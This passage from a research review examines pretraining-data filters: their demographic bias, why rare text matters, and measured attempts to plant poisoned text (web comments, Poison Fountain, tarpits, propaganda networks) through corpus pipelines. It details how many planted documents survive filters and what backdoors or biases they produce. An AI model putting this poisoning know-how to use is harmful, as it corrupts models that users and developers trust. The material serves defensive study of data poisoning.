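In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) looked at the people a text mentions instead of its authors. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, found mentions of people listed in the public database Wikidata, and grouped those people by gender and origin. The label "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Samples contained 128,000 mentions on average, and the table shows the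 share of mentions that each of seven filters removed.

| Filter | Reference set | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | No | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | No | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective toxicity classifier | No | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | No | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
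| profanity-check classifier | No | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | Yes | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | Yes | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The paper's main conclusion, that filtering affects women most, is true of the five filters designed to remove harmful text, though the difference is tiny for Perspective. The two quality classifiers removed more mentions of men, and they removed far more text overall.

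Women accounted for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering. By the figures in the table, the Shutterstock list lowers this share to 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier raises it to 24.7%. Some of the harm filters' removals were intended, since the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed was pornographic actor.

The quality classifiers were poor at removing harmful text. The one trained on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful, so the flagged share of the corpus rose by about a quarter. The one trained on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones.

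*Data Caricatures* (2025) examined African American Language, the varieties of English associated with Black Americans, and found it often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining corpora. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the word list used to build C4 removes a disproportionate amount of this language, so a developer can lose dialect text even without using a reference set.

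### Why a model needs rare examples

Losing rare text matters partly because a model often can't work out the missing cases from common ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why. It treats data as a mixture of many types, a few common and a great many rare, such as bird species in a set of labelled photographs. A training set of n examples will contain some types exactly once.

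When a type of data appears only once in a training set of n examples, the value of memorising that example's label depends on how common the type is. If the type makes up about 1/n of all the data, memorising the label can improve predictions for the whole type and cut the error rate by about 1/n. If the type is far rarer, memorising the label gains almost nothing. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so a learner has to memorise the label in both to get an error rate close to the minimum.

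Feldman turns this into a lower bound:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × K

K is the expected number of one-off examples whose labels the trained model gets wrong. If α stands for the frequency of a type, then

τ = E[α² (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α (1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

which is the expected frequency of a type that has appeared exactly once. In his example, there are 50,000 types and 50,000 training examples, and the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum.

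The bound applies to any learning algorithm, including one that filters its data first. If a filter deletes the one-off examples and the model cannot infer their labels from the remaining data, the model has the same loss of accuracy.

A learner can detect a mislabelled example of a common type from the other examples of that type, and memorising it can do harm. But if an example is the only one of its type, the learner does best to trust its label, as long as most labels are right. The learner would trust a planted claim on an obscure subject for the same reason. The survey *SoK* (2023) describes mislabelled or low-quality examples as "statistically indistinguishable" during training from useful examples of rare groups.

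Feldman's theorem is about classification, and a language model has no labels other than the next word. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first empirical test of the theory on language tasks. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), counts the results as support for the theory, but warns that memorising errors may make a model worse when much of the data is wrong. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by arguing that a model can combine features memorised from different rare examples, so each example is useful beyond its own type.

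Tests also show that language models are weak on rare material. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) tested models trained on small corpora and found that performance dropped sharply from frequent words to rare ones. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words, without enlarging the models, improved performance on rare words. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), rare facts often take disproportionately more data to learn, and models frequently give fluent but false answers when asked about them. A filter that removes some of the rare text therefore leaves the model with even less data on the subjects where it already had the least.

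Some evidence also suggests that keeping doubtful text does little damage. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested whether models can learn from pools that include low-quality text and concluded that pretraining is "surprisingly resilient". A developer concerned only with general ability could therefore keep most borderline documents. Keeping them is riskier when backdoors are a concern, because a few hundred planted documents may be enough to create one.

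### Ways to separate hard text from harmful text

One proposal is to score each document with two models, the second slightly better than the first. Suppose the cross-entropy of a dialect page falls from 4.6 to 4.2 bits per word under the better model, while that of random gibberish stays at 9.0. The fall shows that the dialect page is difficult but learnable. RHO-LOSS works similarly, and it did well when the bad examples had random wrong labels.

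Nobody seems to have tested this proposal on planted text. As with RHO-LOSS, poison could be misclassified as valuable text, because a backdoor is learnable too. If the better model were trained only on trusted text, it would still predict the payload poorly, but it would also predict poorly any dialect missing from the trusted text.

Another option is to track each document's loss during training. Common text should become predictable early, rare text later, and noise only if the model memorises it. But poison has no fixed place in this order. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, early stopping gave moderate protection, which suggests that the model learnt that poison late, but a model might learn hundreds of near-identical poisoned documents much earlier.

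GradSentry, a related method that researchers have tried on planted text, uses gradients, which describe how one training step on an example would change the model. It found all the poisoned examples in 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with 10% of the examples poisoned. But every poisoned answer ended with the same invitation to click a link, and Zhao and colleagues say using the method in pretraining needs further study.

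Resampling, which DSIR uses instead of a hard cutoff, gives low-scoring documents some chance of staying in. It keeps poison and rare text at the same rate if they have the same score. If each such document has a one-in-ten chance of staying, 1,000 dialect pages become 100, and 2,500 planted pages become 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' attack. Xie and colleagues and Nait Saada and colleagues disagreed on whether resampling improves models, and neither team planted any poison.

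A developer could also set a separate threshold for each subject or source, so that each page is ranked only against pages of the same kind. The best evidence for this comes from TraceGuard, where CC3M lost 5% of its examples when filtered alone and 41% when mixed with other sources. SAGE's results with balanced examples from every image class also support this approach.

Researchers have tested thresholds that adapt to a whole dataset on data with planted poison, with mixed results. When poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ made up 20% of a corpus, TraceGuard's adaptive threshold removed all of it and cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 4%, while removing a fixed 5% left the rate at 98%. At four poison rates below 5%, however, the adaptive threshold removed 10% of each corpus but none of the poison. Separate thresholds for each subject would have a further weakness on narrow subjects,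 where an attacker can publish more pages than everyone else combined, and the planted pages would then determine what counts as normal.

The last proposal is to have people review the documents that a filter flags. Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest this but did not test it. The evidence from planted data is discouraging, since even Zeng and colleagues' professional inspectors missed most of the subtly altered images.

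Review is more practical for measuring what a filter discards. A reader can usually recognise a recipe, a court judgment or a page in dialect, even if they can't tell whether somebody planted it. A random sample of 1,000 flagged pages is enough to estimate the share of any one kind of text to within about three percentage points. If dialect pages make up 6% of the flagged sample but 0.5% of a random sample of the pool, the developer knows to loosen the threshold for dialect.

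## Measurements of web data and working curation pipelines

Most of the experiments so far tested one filter on a prepared dataset. On the open web, planted text has to get through a whole curation pipeline, and comparison with reference text is only one stage of it. The pipelines for several open corpora are public, so outsiders can run planted text through them and measure how much remains.

### HalfLife

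Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied an attacker who owns no websites and posts comments on other people's. Their method, HalfLife, estimates the chance that an attempt to post on a random crawled page puts a planted comment into the training corpus:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

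They searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found it on 3.4%. They then took stored copies of such pages, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the pipeline of Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open OLMo 3 models. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages containing them passed the filters. The product is

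0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

The 5.5% is the product of three pass rates. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses passed 28.8% of the poisoned pages. A check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained. The English check removed a larger share than the classifier did, presumably because most of the pages were in other languages. An attacker could avoid this by choosing English pages.

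The same pages with their natural comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time. The filters therefore removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages (their recall) and 92.8% of the unpoisoned ones (their false positive rate), a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The pipeline removed most of the poison because it removes most pages of any kind, and the poison's share of the surviving pages hardly changed. One likely reason is that the filters score whole pages, and a short comment has little effect on a page's score. The comparison covers all the filters together, so the classifier alone may have done slightly better or worse.

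### How many comments an attacker would need

An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the corpus (the number that was enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor) would have to try about 190,000 random pages at a success rate of 0.13%. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. If the attacker tried only pages that take comments, the chance of success would be 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and about 6,300 comments would be enough.

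Several things could raise that number. Graf and colleagues examined 372,883 pages with comment software, and only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. For an attacker without accounts, the 3.4% in the formula would fall to about 0.8%. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments, which would be collected only if a crawler visited the page first. The researchers could not measure these losses because they posted only to test sites on their own machines, to avoid harming real sites.

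Some ways of planting text fail before any filter scores it. Graf and colleagues also examined over a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves a page without running its scripts, which load the advertisements. Even when the team ran the scripts, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text did not become part of the page.

### What the comments did to models

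Poisoned text that enters the corpus does not necessarily change the model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, mixed with planted comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's chosen company than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

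The largest model did this 52.5% of the time when trained on clean text, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%. Most of the effect was gone after post-training on clean conversations, when the rates were 51.3% for the clean model and 53.6% and 54.0% for the two poisoned ones. Smaller models kept more of the bias.

The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest rate, 0.001%, amounted to 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of average length. For the smallest model, the same rate came to about 500 comments, and the preference rose by only 3 points. The effect of a fixed share therefore grew with the number of comments. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number matters more than the share, although model size also changed.

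These results suggest that the figure of 250 is too low for an attacker who relies on comments. To noticeably shift a larger model toward this kind of planted preference, an attacker would probably need thousands of surviving comments, and ordinary post-training might undo most of the shift.

### Rewriting pages instead of removing them

Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on about 300 poisoned pages for each of four attacks, asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

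| What the poison contained | Pages on which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the odd strings, including ones too short to affect a page's average score. It also has an advantage over filtering whole pages, since the rest of the page stays in the corpus. But about two thirds of the fluent claims remained. The main trigger was a meaningless string of four letters, and a rewriting model might be more likely to keep an ordinary file path like the one Hu and colleagues used.

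Like filtering, rewriting could also cause a corpus to lose rare legitimate text. A page in African American Language would probably no longer be in that language after being paraphrased in the style of Wikipedia, even though the page would stay in the corpus.

### Tools that people already use

Some opponents of generative AI already serve planted text to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied three of their tools in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. Poison Fountain is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors, and website owners can forward a crawler's requests to it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes fills its pages with text from a Markov generator, a program that chooses each word based only on the few words before it, so the text is locally plausible but makes no sense as a whole. Iocaine's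 pages contain little more than titles and links made of strings of words.

The team collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026, and three people checked a sample of 322 for errors. They found defects in 66.5% of the code and 69.6% of the prose. One piece of code, for example, saved an empty value exactly when it should have saved a real one. Another document warned about a version of Python that does not exist.

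To see whether a pipeline would remove such code, the researchers used the one for StarCoder2, an open family of models for programming. It kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering. The StarCoder2 pipeline checks for duplicates, machine-generated files, very long lines and similar surface features, so it could not detect a reversed condition.

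The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output and did not measure the defect rate of real code, some of which is also broken. StarCoder2 takes its code from public repositories, not web pages, so somebody would first have to upload the poisoned code to one. At least one other tool already uploads poisoned code to public repositories automatically.

### The same text in three web pipelines

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also rebuilt the pipelines of three web corpora (FineWeb, C4 and DCLM) and measured how much of each kind of text passed.

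| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

FineWeb removed a larger share of Poison Fountain's prose than of ordinary English web pages. Of the crawled pages that passed the language check, FineWeb kept 33% and C4 kept 47%. The poison seems to pass both pipelines more easily than real pages in the whole unfiltered crawl do, but only 28% of that crawl was in English.

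The FineWeb pipeline, which involved no comparison with a trusted set, removed 87% of the poison, but for a reason unrelated to the errors. One rule, which requires most of the words in a document to contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals. Most of Poison Fountain's prose imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols. The pipeline also removed 99.7% of 2,000 real technical documents of similar length from seven open-source projects.

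In the tarpit experiments, the share of pages of generated text that passed FineWeb's filters also depended heavily on layout and punctuation, ranging from almost none to over 90%. The survival rate measured for one version of a tool may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for the next version.

### What the DCLM classifier rewards

The DCLM pipeline let through almost none of Poison Fountain's prose, but its classifier contributed little to that result. On its own, the classifier scored 42.6% of the prose above the cutoff, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. Filtering with the classifier alone would therefore have made the poison almost four times as common relative to ordinary English pages.

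This is expected from a likelihood ratio. The classifier's reference set consists of instructions and explanations, so the classifier favours text that explains how to do something. Poison Fountain's imitation manuals resemble such text, and their mistakes do not make them look less like manuals.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English and French language models, shows how strong this preference can be even for text that no attacker planted. The developers mixed questions from standard tests into a large web corpus and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. The DCLM classifier placed every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make each of these questions about 20 times as common in the remaining data, and would do the same for any planted text that ranked as high.

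The classifier also rated 89.7% of Iocaine's word strings above the cutoff, but in the full pipeline the language check and the rule-based filters removed all of the strings before they reached the classifier. Nepenthes's text passed the rules easily because it has the same mix of words as real prose, but the classifier then rejected nearly all of it. The rules and the classifier thus each caught nonsense that the other would have let through, but neither checks whether a fluent statement is true.

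Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested three attacks published by other researchers, using poisoned documents and clean versions of the same documents. One set consisted of film reviews with a rare trigger word, another of code, and the third of chatbot answers that comply with harmful requests when a trigger appears. The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points. In some tests the poisoned chatbot answers survived more often than the clean ones, because they replaced short refusals with longer, fluent text. The trigger word in the reviews lowered their survival rate by 3.4 points when the researchers added a perplexity filter, but had no effect in the three web pipelines, which do not include one.

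### What has reached the crawls

Some of this text is already in public archives. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three addresses that served tool output, all run by the tools' developers. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, while 495 came from Nepenthes and 55 from a tarpit built by a blogger.

The researchers then searched the part of FineWeb built from two 2025 crawls, which contains over 443 million documents, and found one page from Nepenthes. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in those crawls, and the rebuilt pipeline passes about 3% of such pages, so about one would be expected to get through. A single page of nonsense is harmless, but the match is some evidence that the rebuilt pipeline behaves like the real one. Poison Fountain did not yet exist when the crawls behind that version of FineWeb ended.

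A simple search for copies would not have found Poison Fountain's output elsewhere, because the service writes a new text for every request and each error the auditors confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses. The poison therefore also lacks the repeated content that the best filters for fine-tuning data relied on.

Political campaigns have placed far more text in the archives. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, Common Crawl held 37 English-language pages from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab believes the network almost certainly exists to influence language models.

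How private developers handle such pages is unknown. Meta, for example, applies its own filters before training. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, without post-training. When given the opening sentence of an article about biological laboratories by the Russian state outlet RT, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But the researchers could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages. The test cannot show whether Meta's filters removed those pages or the model trained on them without memorising them.

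Openly published state media are easier to trace because their web addresses are known. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted pages from state-owned and state-influenced news outlets that had passed the filters of FineWeb and its multilingual successor. The count included independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Together, the counted outlets supplied 0.36% of FineWeb's English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, but 17.8% of the successor's pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, another open corpus, closely match state-coordinated text. That is about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

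State media publish a lot of ordinary news and are not poison in the sense of a hidden backdoor. But the figures show how little honest text an attacker would have to outweigh in a small language. A strict filter that removed all state media would also discard more than a sixth of the Uyghur pages.

### Checks on where text comes from

None of these pipelines includes a score designed to detect poison. The DCLM classifier comes closest, but its reference set is not trusted. The measurements therefore do not show how a cross-entropy difference with a verified trusted set would perform. The Poison Fountain collection would be a good first test, with and without genuine manuals in the trusted set.

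Both teams suggest using information about where a text came from. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues point out that all three addresses they found in Common Crawl had been announced on Reddit, so a developer could have blocked them without analysing the text. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text during extraction, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to find recently added comments.

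Unlike the scores in this section, these checks would work equally well on fluent and garbled poison. But they also have false positives. A developer who strips out every comment would lose much of the web's informal writing, including dialect and conversation that encyclopedias lack.
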